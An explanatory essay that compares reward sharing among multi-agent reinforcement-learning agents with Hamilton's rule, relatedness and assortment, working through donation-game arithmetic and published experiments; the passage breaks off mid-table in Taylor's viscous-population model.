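# Reward sharing among AI agents, inclusive fitness and assortment

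## Social dilemmas, shared reward and relatedness

Reward sharing trains several AI agents together, with each agent learning partly from its own successes and partly from the others'. Designers use it to get cooperation from agents that would otherwise look after themselves. Since the 1960s, evolutionary biologists have worked on the similar problem of how natural selection, which works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, can produce animals that help others even when helping reduces their own reproduction. The condition they found looks almost exactly like the condition for cooperation under a shared reward, but it is an open question whether the two have more in common than their algebra.

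The donation game is about the smallest setting in which the problem appears. Two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to help. Helping costs the helper c = 1 and gives the other player b = 3. A player's own score then depends on both decisions:

| | The other player helps | The other player does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 2 | −1 |
| Player does not help | 3 | 0 |

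Helping lowers a player's own score by 1 whatever the other player does (from 3 to 2 if the other helps, and from 0 to −1 if the other doesn't). A player who cares only about its own score therefore never helps. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, although each would have gotten 2 if both had helped.

Games of this kind are social dilemmas. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines them by three conditions: the group's total goes up whenever an agent cooperates, each agent does better by acting selfishly, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal selfishness. The donation game meets all three, with each act of help adding 2 to the total. So does the paper's example of villagers logging a shared forest, where each extra tree felled profits one villager but harms the whole village.

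### Two learners in the donation game

A learning agent cannot read the payoff table, so it has to find out by trial that helping does not benefit it. In reinforcement learning, the agent has a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. After the agent acts, it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely and those followed by low reward less likely. With several agents, the simplest arrangement is to give each its own policy and its own reward and let each learn as though the others were a fixed part of the environment.

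Suppose agent 1 helps with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's average reward is 3q − p. Its training can change only p, and increasing p lowers that average whatever q is. If both probabilities start at one half, each agent averages 1 per round. But agent 1 averages 0.5 in rounds when it helps and 1.5 in rounds when it doesn't, so training makes it help less often. The same happens to agent 2. As p and q fall towards zero, both averages fall from 1 to 0, even though each adjustment raised the reward of the agent that made it, taking the other's behaviour as given. Agent 1 loses reward because it receives less help, which is the 3q term, and nothing in its training ties that term to its own actions.

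The same can happen in richer games. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of two to seven agents in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard. Apples there regrow faster when more are left unpicked, and a bare patch never regrows. Groups of up to four kept the orchard going, but larger groups quickly ate everything, which left all the agents worse off. An agent that picks an apple keeps the whole apple but bears only a fraction of the loss from slower regrowth, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows.

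### Sharing the reward

With reward sharing, each agent trains on its own reward plus w times the other agent's reward. The number w, called the reward weight, is how much another agent's reward counts in an agent's training relative to its own. At w = 0, each agent trains only on its own reward, as before. At w = 1, each agent trains on the sum of both rewards, which is called team reward.

Helping still lowers the helper's own reward by 1, but it now also adds 3w to the helper's training reward through the other agent's gain. Agent 1's average training reward is therefore (3w − 1)p + (3 − w)q. Training increases p when 3w − 1 is positive, that is, when w > 1/3. More generally, if helping lowers the helper's own reward by c and raises the other agent's by b, training favors helping when wb > c.

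With w = 1/2, an agent facing a helper gets a training reward of 3 for helping and 2.5 for not helping. Facing a non-helper, it gets 0.5 for helping and 0 for not helping. Helping therefore earns a higher training reward in both cases. But whatever the value of w, helping still lowers the agent's own score (shown in the table above) by 1, which matters whenever agents are compared by their own scores.

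Some papers describe the same arrangement using a retained share, s, which is the fraction of its own reward that each agent keeps before dividing the rest equally among the others. With two agents, w = (1 − s)/s, because only the relative weight on the two rewards affects which action is better. Willis and colleagues (2023) show that in a two-player game with the same stakes as the donation game, cooperation becomes the better choice when each player keeps less than three quarters of its reward, which is again equivalent to w > 1/3.

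They also have a three-player version, in which the players stand in a ring and each can help only the next one. If each player has to share equally with the other two, it can keep at most 3/5 of its rewards. If it shares only with the player who can help it, it can keep up to 3/4. In both cases, the threshold is a weight of 1/3 on the reward of the one player the agent can help. The rest of the sharing doesn't change what anyone does, because a weight on the reward of a player the agent cannot affect has no influence on its training.

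This also held for learning agents in two of the three games tested. Willis and colleagues took seven agents that had already learned to strip the orchard and lowered the retained share step by step. The group's average total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward (w = 1/3) and 540 when each kept 29% (w = 0.4). In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agent stops harvesting to clean a river, the best result came at a retained share of 25% (w = 0.5). In the recorded run, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards. The exact thresholds are somewhat uncertain because they rest on five training runs per game. Sharing did not help in the third game, which involved mushrooms. That game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because cooperating was already in the interest of a selfish agent that learned to look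 far enough ahead.

### Hamilton's rule

The biological counterpart dates from 1964, when W. D. Hamilton published two papers on social behaviour. In the first, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, he pointed out that the mathematical models of selection then in use left almost no room for a trait that on average disadvantages its bearer. Parental care was the main exception. Hamilton addressed this by tracking copies of genes. A gene that makes its bearer help a sister loses copies because the bearer has fewer offspring, but it gains copies through the sister's extra offspring, to the extent that the sister also carries the gene.

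The resulting condition is Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when rb > c, where b and c now count offspring and r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. Hamilton expressed this as a ratio, with the benefit having to be more than 1/r times the cost. The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost for a full sibling, four times for a half-sibling and eight times for a first cousin. In the donation game, where the benefit is three times the cost, r must be greater than 1/3, so selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) but not a half-sibling (r = 1/4).

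Relatedness, r, measures genetic similarity relative to the population average, although people often describe it as the fraction of genes that two relatives have in common. Suppose half the population has a gene variant that makes its bearers help, and a bearer gives up one offspring so that a random stranger can have three more. On average, half of the extra offspring will have the variant, the same proportion as in the population, so they don't make it more common. But the lost offspring is always a bearer's, so the variant becomes less common overall. Hamilton called the part of an act's effect that only reproduces the existing mix of genes the "diluting effect", and it has no influence on the direction of selection.

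Relatedness therefore counts only likeness above the population average. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, an article on cooperation among sperm cells, give the formula

r = (p_R − p) / (p_A − p),

where p_A is how common the gene variant is among the actors, p_R how common it is among the recipients, and p how common it is in the population. With a variant at one half, a stranger has a one-half chance of matching the actor, and r = (1/2 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 0. A sister has a three-quarters chance, and r = (3/4 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/2. Put the raw fractions into Hamilton's rule by mistake and the stranger comes out at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, comfortably more than the cost of 1, so that selection would seem to favour helping absolutely everybody.

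The value of r therefore always depends on the population it is measured against. Pizzari and Foster give the example of two honeybee queens fighting over one colony. The queens are typically half-sisters, so their relatedness is about 0.25 when measured against all the bees in the area, which makes a fight to the death hard to explain. But each queen competes only with the other. Measured against the average of the two, their relatedness is −1, because each is less like her opponent than expected by chance.

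Relatedness, r, does not require a family, so the idea can be extended to AI agents, which have no parents. In *Relatedness and altruism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes r as a statistical association between the genes of those who act and the genes of those they affect, which can't be read off a family tree alone. Something has to maintain the association, such as animals staying near where they were born or recognising their kin. Birch gives the example of a gene in fire ants that gives queens a particular odour and also leads workers with the gene to spare those queens while decapitating the others. The workers favour fellow carriers of that gene, whatever their kinship otherwise.

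Hamilton's other lasting concept was inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is its number of offspring, excluding the effects of help or harm from others, plus its own effects on the offspring of others, each multiplied by relatedness. Between two siblings in the donation game, helping changes the helper's inclusive fitness by −1 + 1/2 × 3 = +0.5. This sum excludes the 3 that the helper may get back, because those offspring count towards the sibling's inclusive fitness and would otherwise be counted twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, restate the idea as an approximation in which selection leads organisms to look *as if* they were designed to maximise this quantity. They were answering biologists who want to replace the concept, which still has critics after sixty years.

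### Two quantities behind one inequality

The inequalities wb > c and rb > c have the same form, with the reward weight w in place of relatedness r. In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton wrote that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to relatedness. That sounds much like a reward weight, but the word "seem" is important, because a bird that gives an alarm call need not value anything. Relatedness is a statistical fact about whom the bird's actions reach, and selection over many generations produced the behaviour. A designer sets a reward weight directly, as part of training a particular agent, to determine what that agent is trained to value. The designer can choose any number, whoever the agent later meets.

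Reward sharing and relatedness can each occur without the other. Suppose an agent trained at w = 1/2 is placed among strangers who are no likelier than average to be helpers. Relatedness is zero, but the agent has learned to help and presumably keeps doing so, losing 1 from its own score each time. If somebody then keeps only the agents with the highest individual scores, the helpers will be discarded first. In the opposite case, training gives no weight to anyone else's reward, but helpers mostly happen to meet other helpers. The helpers can then end up with higher scores, and copying the successful agents will spread helping even though no agent was trained to value another's reward. Something close to this has happened in the laboratory. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports on evolving robots for which the 1964 rule accurately predicted when altruism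 would evolve, even though the genes interacted in ways that broke several of the rule's usual assumptions.

Work that applies Hamilton's rule to AI does not always distinguish w from r. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes defining relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals, which makes it a design choice and so closer to w than to r. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, weight rewards by the raw share of matching artificial genes, so even two agents of average similarity are trained partly on each other's rewards. Both approaches are fine as engineering, but a finding that such agents obey "Hamilton's rule" is primarily a finding about reward weights.

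Which of these quantities shapes what a trained agent becomes? Does the result extend to agents with whom it never shared a reward?

The formulas for shared reward and relatedness have somewhat different implications for outsiders. An agent trained with a weight of 1/2 on its teammates' reward and zero on everyone else's has no reason to give up reward to help an outsider, or to harm one unless the harm brings its own side some reward. One would expect it to be indifferent to outsiders. Relatedness, however, is measured relative to the population average, so if insiders are above average, outsiders must be below it. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and a gene variant is present in three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other. A carrier in the first group then has a relatedness of (1/4 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = −1/2 to the other group. With many groups, the figure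 for a typical outsider shrinks towards zero. Negative relatedness is also necessary for spite, which means harming another while also harming oneself. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) use mathematical models to show that spite can evolve only when individuals direct the harm at those less similar to them than average. Hamilton already expected some hostility towards strangers in 1964, although he admitted that his examples of animals turning on unfamiliar-looking neighbours were "rather few and feeble".

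There are four positions on how much of this carries over to trained agents. On the inclusive fitness view, a reward weight corresponds to relatedness, and an agent will learn to treat others roughly in proportion to the weights it trained with. On the assortment view, the outcome depends on population structure, meaning who interacts and who competes with whom, and helping lasts where its benefits fall mostly on other helpers. On the group selection view, team reward makes whole groups succeed or fail together, so training should produce agents suited to their own group's success, perhaps at the expense of other groups. The fourth position is an objection to the other three, that training is not natural selection. An algorithm can adjust a single policy repeatedly without anything reproducing or dying out, so a rule about the spread of genes may not apply to it.

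## The inclusive fitness view of shared reward

On the inclusive fitness view, a designer sets the weight w that an AI agent's training gives to another agent's reward, much as ancestry sets the relatedness r between two animals. In the donation game, agent 1's average training reward was (3w − 1)p + (3 − w)q, where p is agent 1's probability of helping and q is agent 2's. An animal that helps with probability p in the same game changes its inclusive fitness by (3r − 1)p. If w equals r, the two expressions differ only in the q term, which inclusive fitness leaves out. That term doesn't affect which of agent 1's actions does better, because agent 1's training cannot change q.

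One could argue that the idea fits trained agents better than it fits animals. Organisms at best look as if they maximise inclusive fitness, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy to increase a number whose formula the designer wrote. The designer can also give each pair of agents its own weight, just as an animal is related to its siblings, half-siblings and cousins to different degrees. If the benefit of helping is between two and four times the cost, an agent should learn to help a partner whose reward it weights at 1/2 but not one whose reward it weights at 1/4, and anyone can work this out before training starts.

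The inclusive fitness view holds only if training finds the actions that the weights favour, which it mostly has in experiments so far. The weights must also behave like relatedness, which is much more doubtful.

### Agents with artificial genes

Rosseau and colleagues take the idea most literally. They give each agent a genotype, a string of numbers that has no effect on what the agent can do. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Each agent then trains on its own reward plus h times the reward of every other agent, so h takes the place of w. For example, agents with the genotypes [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 0] match at three of four positions and weight each other's rewards at 3/4. *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a 2022 workshop version of the same work by Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé,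 uses the payoffs of the donation game with b and c left open, so helping is the better choice whenever hb > c.

In the first experiment, each genotype is a string of six genes with two variants each, and there is one agent for each of the 64 possible genotypes. At every step, each agent plays all the others and itself. It can tell which opponent it is facing, but it never sees the opponent's genotype and keeps no record of what that opponent did before. It uses Q-learning, keeping a table that estimates the reward from helping and from not helping each opponent, and updating these estimates after each game. The agent therefore starts without knowing who its relatives are and has to learn from its own reward which opponents it benefits from helping.

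At each of three cost-benefit ratios, agents learned to help partners whose similarity was above roughly the threshold that hb > c predicts. This happened whether the population started out helping, not helping or mixed. Without the similarity-weighted reward, no agents helped. Because similarity goes up in sixths, one can also count how many others an agent should help. With b = 3 and c = 1, it should learn to help 41 of the 63 others and refuse 7. The remaining 15 have a similarity of exactly 1/3, so helping them doesn't change its training reward.

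This experiment is a weak test of Hamilton's rule because the agents learn only from immediate reward, the reward formula contains h, and simple arithmetic determines which of the two options is better for each opponent. Strictly speaking, it shows that Q-learning can solve 64 small problems at once. Still, the agents did distinguish near relatives from distant ones without seeing any genes, an ability a designer might well want.

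In the second experiment, agents cannot recognise their opponents, so each agent has one policy for everyone it meets. The strings have three genes, which gives eight genotypes, and each community consists of eight agents with the same genotype. The set-up imitates limited dispersal, in which animals stay near their birthplace and so mostly meet relatives. Two agents from different communities are η times as likely to be neighbours as two agents from the same community. At η = 1, community does not affect who meets whom. Rosseau and colleagues keep the average number of neighbours at nine throughout.

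The point at which such agents should start to help follows from these numbers. An agent has 7 fellow community members, all with a similarity of 1. Of the seven other genotypes, three differ from its own in one gene (h = 2/3), three differ in two (h = 1/3) and one differs in all three (h = 0). With eight agents of each, the similarities of the 56 outsiders add up to 8 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 24. Since each outsider is only η times as likely to be a neighbour, the average similarity between an agent and its neighbours is

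(7 + 24η) / (7 + 56η).

Each act of help takes c from the helper's training reward and adds, on average, b times the average similarity between the helper and its neighbours. Helping therefore increases the helper's reward when b/c is greater than 1 divided by the average similarity. At η = 1, an agent has on average one neighbour from its own community and eight from outside. The average similarity is 0.49, so b/c must exceed about 2.03. At η = 0.1, five neighbours are from its own community and four from outside, on average. The average similarity rises to 0.75, and b/c only has to exceed about 1.34.

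The published results in Rosseau and colleagues' figure show the same trend, with more cooperation at higher b/c and at lower η. The links between agents are random, so an agent with many outsiders for neighbours needs a higher b/c to cooperate than one with few. Cooperation should therefore rise gradually around the threshold instead of jumping.

But the figure also shows some cooperation among agents with no similarity weighting. These agents put zero weight on others' rewards, so helping always lowers their reward by 1, and by the calculation they should never do it. Rosseau and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is that the agents explore less as training goes on. An agent that tries not helping when its neighbours aren't helping either will record a low estimate for not helping, and may then try it too rarely to correct the estimate. If so, the weights are not quite enough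 to predict what the agents will do, even in a game with two actions.

### Robots that give way

Brooks Butler and Magnus Egerstedt apply Hamilton's rule without any learning. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated robots travel to separate destinations and push apart when they come too close. Before each movement, a robot checks whether it satisfies the rule and adjusts the movement if it doesn't.

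The cost of a movement is the progress towards its own destination that the robot gives up. The benefit is the improvement in a neighbour's progress. Relatedness is the importance of the neighbour's task divided by that of the robot's own. Cost and benefit must be in the same units, but steering changes the robot's own progress at once, while the neighbour's progress changes one step later, as the push between them changes. Butler and Egerstedt therefore measure both by acceleration towards the destination rather than speed.

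In one simulation, two robots have to swap places and would normally block each other head-on. If their tasks are equally important, both swerve and get past. If the blue robot's task is less important, it first backs away from its own destination and then takes the longer detour. In another simulation, with eight robots, one has an importance of 1,000,000, another has 1,000 and the rest have 1. The other seven all change course to avoid the most important one. Butler and Egerstedt also prove that if every robot follows the rule and neighbours influence each other, the group's total progress, weighted by importance, converges. When one robot retreats, the advance of others makes up for it. The rule accounts only for the immediate effect of each movement, though, and Butler and Egerstedt leave planning ahead to future work.

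These weights are hard to see as relatedness. An ordinary robot's "relatedness" to the most important one is a million, while in the other direction it is a millionth. Multiplying both sides of the rule by the importance of the robot's own task shows that the neighbours' gains, weighted by importance, must be at least as large as the robot's own loss, weighted the same way. Every robot uses the same scale, so in effect they all work for one common total. When all tasks are equally important, this is team reward. Animal relatives don't share a common total, because each of two full siblings counts itself at 1 and the other at 1/2, so they can disagree over which of them should get a meal.

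### How much sharing is enough

Designers tend to start with a game in which agents fail to cooperate and ask how much reward sharing would get them to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) answer this with the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do.

In the three-player ring, this level is 3/5 under equal sharing, and uneven transfers raise it to 3/4. Willis and colleagues compare the ring with a game in which the benefit of 3 is split between the other two players, 1.5 each. The level under equal sharing is again 3/5, but uneven transfers don't raise it, because each player needs the help of both others.

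With n players and equal sharing, the level in both games is b/(b + (n − 1)c). For seven players that is 1/3, and for a hundred it is about 3%. This makes it look as though cooperation gets ever harder as the group grows. But it depends on how one measures the sharing. An agent that keeps a share s and divides the rest equally gives each of the others (1 − s)/(n − 1), and receives the same fraction of each of their rewards. Dividing that by s gives the reward weight:

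w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

When s is at the self-interest level, the weight w that agents need to put on each other's rewards is c/b, which is 1/3 here for any number of players. Agents keep less of their own reward in larger groups only because they share with more agents. This supports the inclusive fitness view, since Hamilton's threshold also depends on cost and benefit and not on population size.

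Uneven transfers can help even when every player affects every other. Willis and colleagues also consider a ring of such players, in which the effect halves with each step of distance. Under equal sharing, the fraction of their rewards that players can keep falls towards zero as the ring grows, but if they share only with their two nearest neighbours, they can keep 3/7 however large the ring is.

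Sharing can affect how much agents help, as well as whether they do. In an example from Willis and colleagues (2025), n players each have a dollar and can put any part of it into a fund, which multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among the players. The first part of each player's contribution gets a larger multiplier than the rest. An agent gains by contributing as long as s, the share of its reward that it keeps, is less than the multiplier divided by n. With four players and multipliers of 3 for the first part and 2 for the rest, agents that keep more than 3/4 of their reward contribute nothing, those that keep between 1/2 and 3/4 contribute the first part, and those that keep less than 1/2 contribute the whole dollar.

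Nobody can calculate the level directly for games like the orchard, where agents make thousands of small decisions. Willis and colleagues estimated it from the runs in which they lowered the retained share step by step. They took the level to be the largest retained share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they observed. Expressed as a reward weight, the estimated threshold is between 1/3 and 0.4 in the orchard and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game.

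Read backwards, Hamilton's rule suggests that an agent that holds back in the orchard gives up roughly a third to two fifths of what the others gain. This is a loose reading, because actions in these games don't have a fixed cost and benefit. In Clean Up, for instance, pollution falls only if at least two agents clean at the same time, so a lone cleaner bears the full cost and achieves almost nothing, while a second cleaner makes a large difference.

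Willis and colleagues also trained groups whose members had learned the game with no other agents present. These groups learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the threshold, although they took longer. Agents that have already settled into grabbing everything need more sharing than those that haven't, and neither wb > c nor rb > c has a term for this history. Agents at the threshold also did better than agents on a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest this was because each agent could more easily tell what its own actions had achieved.

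Equal weights also don't settle who should help when not everyone needs to. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the total reward is highest if exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of its own reward and shares the rest equally, each of the three possible pairs is a stable outcome, but the players still have to agree on one. Uneven transfers can single out one pair, but the players then keep only 3/11 of their own rewards.

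### Putting the schemes on one scale

The best-known use of reward sharing is OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Each agent controlled one character, or hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting with the name "team spirit", written τ. A hero's training reward is (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. The hero's own reward is also part of that average, so it counts for (1 − τ) + τ/n in total, while each teammate's reward counts for τ/n. The reward weight is therefore

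w = τ / (n(1 − τ) + τ).

With five agents, a team spirit of 0.5, halfway along the scale from selfishness to team reward, gives a w of only 0.5/3, or 1/6. In a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, agents with that weight would not help each other; they would need a team spirit above 5/7.

OpenAI started team spirit at 0.3, where w is about 0.08, and raised it to 1 during training. In a second full training run, OpenAI raised it only from 0.3 to 0.8 (w = 4/9), and the agents reached the same level of skill. In smaller tests, agents with a team spirit of zero improved fastest at the very beginning, but agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them.

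The weight of 1/6 understates how much these agents had in common, because it applies only to rewards that went to a single hero, such as those for gold, experience and health. Every hero got the full reward for winning or for destroying an enemy tower, regardless of team spirit. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. At a team spirit of 0.5, this gives each enemy's reward a weight of −1/3, twice the size of the weight on a teammate's.

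Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a preference for equality. For two agents with positive rewards, each trains on

(α·R_self^ρ + (1 − α)·R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The number α sets how selfish the agent is, and a lower ρ makes it more averse to inequality. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum with w = (1 − α)/α. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3, which makes w = 7/3, so that the other agent's reward counts for more than twice the agent's own. An agent with that weight would give up 1 to bring its partner 0.5, even though this lowers the total.

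At lower values of ρ, the weight on a small addition to the other agent's reward depends on how the two agents' rewards compare. It equals (1 − α)/α times (R_self/R_other)^(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.2, the value Wei and colleagues chose for their version of Clean Up, the weight is about 1.3 if the other agent has twice as much reward and about 4.1 if it has half as much. Relatedness differs because a hungry sister is no more closely related than a well-fed one. In Hamilton's rule, her hunger is counted in the benefit, b.

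The results were good, at least for two agents. In a hard version of the game, where cleaning attempts failed half the time, both agents did substantial cleaning in nine runs out of ten. When the agents trained on their average reward instead (w = 1), in all ten runs one cleaned while the other only picked apples, and the group earned about 40% less. Wei and colleagues then varied α and ρ separately. More weight on the other agent's reward led to more cleaning. A stronger preference for equality hardly changed the total cleaning but divided it more evenly.

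The table converts an example of each scheme to the same scale. The last column gives the benefit-to-cost ratio above which an agent should help one other agent.

| Scheme | Example | Reward weight w | Helping pays when b/c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained share | Seven agents, each keeps 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Team spirit | Five agents, τ = 0.3 | 0.08 | 12.7 |
| Team spirit | Five agents, τ = 0.5 | 1/6 | 6 |
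| Team spirit | Five agents, τ = 0.8 | 4/9 | 2.25 |
| Team reward | Any number of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Genetic similarity | Half the genes match | 1/2 | 2 |
| Task importance | The other's task matters twice as much | 2 | 0.5 |
| Altruism and fairness | α = 0.3, equal rewards so far | 7/3 | 0.43 |

### Similarity is not relatedness

None of these weights measures relatedness, not even the one that comes from genes. The same confusion has arisen in biology. In 1978 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn objected that members of a species share nearly all their genes, so by Hamilton's rule selection should favour helping everyone. This puzzle is now called Washburn's paradox.

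Richard Dawkins answered it the following year. He imagined a population whose members help everybody, joined by a few individuals that help only close kin. The universal helpers help both types, while the kin helpers mostly help other kin helpers, so kin helping spreads. This happens even if the two types are almost identical in the rest of their genes.

The artificial genes have the same problem. When all 64 genotypes are present, each gene variant occurs in half the agents, and two agents picked at random match on half their genes. Relatedness is then

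r = (h − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 2h − 1.

A similarity of 3/4 corresponds to a relatedness of 1/2, and a similarity of 1/2 to a relatedness of zero. Rosseau and colleagues call the condition hb > c equivalent to Hamilton's rule, but for these agents the two conditions disagree about most of the population. With six genes, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the comparison looks like this:

| Similarity h | Number of other agents | Relatedness r | Agent that trains on h | Would selection favour helping? |
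|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 6 | 2/3 | Helps | Yes |
| 2/3 | 15 | 1/3 | Helps | Break-even |
| 1/2 | 20 | 0 | Helps | No |
| 1/3 | 15 | −1/3 | Break-even | No |
| 1/6 | 6 | −2/3 | Refuses | No |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Refuses | No |

The agent helps 41 others, while selection would clearly favour helping only 6. Twenty of the 41 are no more similar to it than a random member of the population, so selection would not favour helping them no matter how large the benefit.

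Raw similarity also depends on genes that don't vary. Suppose the designer adds six genes to every string and sets them to the same value in all the agents. The similarity between strangers rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and every agent becomes more helpful. But the agents differ from each other exactly as before, and their relatedness hasn't changed.

A designer could fix this by allowing many variants of each gene, so that strangers hardly ever match and h comes close to r. Training on 2h − 1 instead of h would also work, but each agent would then put a negative weight on the rewards of 22 of the other 63 agents. Training would reward it for harming them, which few designers are likely to want.

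Neither fix would last if the population changed. Rosseau and colleagues plan a version in which agents reproduce and their genes mutate. If one lineage took over, average similarity would rise. Two agents that match on 3/4 of their genes would still give each other's rewards a weight of 3/4, but their relatedness would fall from 1/2 when the average similarity is 1/2 to zero when it reaches 3/4.

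A defender of the inclusive fitness view can reply that none of this matters to a designer, because the agents do roughly what their weights favour and the designer can choose those weights without consulting any population average. That's true, but it gives up most of what made the comparison with biology interesting. The designer can still use the rule to work out which action earns more training reward, but not to predict which agents would become more common if people kept the successful ones and discarded the rest.

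The two questions can have very different answers in the network of eight communities. If similarity is replaced with relatedness, an agent's average relatedness to its neighbours is (7 − 8η)/(7 + 56η). At η = 0.1, this raises the required b/c from 1.34 to 2.03. At η = 1, the average is slightly below zero, so selection would not favour helping at any benefit. Agents that train on raw similarity should still help their neighbours there once b/c is above 2.03, because helping increases their training reward.

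## The assortment view and population structure

Helping can spread by natural selection only if helpers receive more help than non-helpers do. Otherwise helpers always score lower, because helping lowers their own score, and they become rarer as non-helpers multiply. On the assortment view, it doesn't matter what directs more of the help to helpers.

Kinship is one source of assortment, because a helper's relatives are more likely than average to carry a gene for helping. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, quotes a 1975 article in which Hamilton argued that the reason altruists end up living together is unimportant. They may be kin, they may recognise each other, or a single gene may affect both their helpfulness and where they like to live. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, call assortment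 the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve.

### The algebra of assortment

The basic calculation doesn't require genetics. Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a population of "hardwired" cooperators and defectors, in which the type with the higher average score reproduces faster. Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)p. This is as if each individual met its own type with probability r and otherwise met a random member of the population.

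The average scores are then

helper: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-helper: b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the terms with p and leaves rb − c. Helpers therefore do better exactly when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. With r = 0.4, b = 3 and c = 1, the scores are:

| Share of helpers | Chance that a helper meets a helper | Chance that a non-helper meets a helper | Helper's average score | Non-helper's average score |
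|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 1.82 | 1.62 |

Helpers lead by 0.2 in every row, so they take over whatever their starting share. At r = 0.2, they would trail by 0.4 in every row and die out.

The r in this calculation equals relatedness, (p_R − p)/(p_A − p). Every actor is a helper, so p_A = 1, and p_R is a helper's chance of meeting a helper. Substituting these values gives r.

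The helpers' lead is constant only because the cost and benefit of helping don't depend on what the other player does. If two players who help each other each get an extra 1, then with r = 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1, the lead becomes 0.8p − 0.2. Helpers die out if they start below a quarter of the population and take over if they start above it. Clean Up, where a lone cleaner achieves almost nothing, is probably closer to this case than to the plain donation game.

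Siblings show how kinship produces assortment. If each child takes its disposition from one parent at random, two siblings take it from the same parent half the time and are then certain to match. Otherwise they take it from different parents, who match only by chance, so r = 1/2. Alger and Weibull (2013) point out in *Homo Moralis* that this holds whether children inherit the disposition or learn it.

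They also give an example without any kin. In a class of 100 business students, a teacher changes the business ethics of 40, and half of all graduates later go into partnership with a classmate. A student with the new ethics has about a 20% chance of getting a partner who shares them (39/99 × 1/2), even though nobody can see anyone else's ethics. If there are many schools, students from other classes have almost no chance of getting such a partner, so r is about 0.2. That is too low for helping to spread in the donation game with b = 3, where about 85% of graduates would have to choose a classmate. AI agents could become assorted in similar ways, for instance if copies of one policy mostly worked with each other or if a designer deliberately paired cooperative learners.

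### Neighbours as rivals

It also matters whom helpers compete with. Suppose a developer runs many pairs of agents through the donation game and, in each pair, replaces the lower scorer with a copy of the higher. A helper that meets a non-helper scores −1 against 3 and is replaced. Two agents of the same type tie, so helpers can never increase in number, even at r = 0.99. If the developer keeps the same pairings but lets the number of copies rise in step with an agent's score across the whole population, r = 0.4 is enough for helpers to spread.

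Animals with limited dispersal fall between these extremes. Their neighbours tend to be kin, which favours helping, but neighbours' offspring also compete with each other for food and nesting places. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out how the two effects balance.

In Taylor's model, a very large population lives on patches, each with room for N breeding females. A helper has c fewer offspring, and all N females on the patch, including the helper, share b extra offspring equally. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on the patch with probability f or leaves for a distant one where it has no relatives. All the offspring on a patch, natives and arrivals, then compete for its N places. Taylor assumes that b and c are small compared with the total number of offspring, so they are best read as relative amounts.

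Take N = 4 and f = 2/3, and let females reproduce without males, which is the simplest version. The first step is to find R, the average relatedness between two offspring born on the same patch. They have the same mother with probability 1/4. If they don't, both mothers are natives of the patch with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and are then themselves related by R. So

R = 1/4 + 3/4 × 4/9 × R,

which gives R = 3/8. This is also a helper's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, some of which are her own.

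With b = 3 and c = 1, her act has three effects on her inclusive fitness:

| Effect | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| She has one fewer offspring | −1 × 1 | −1 |
| The patch gains three offspring | 3 × 3/8 | +1.125 |
| The net gain of two crowds out others | −2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/8 | −0.333 |

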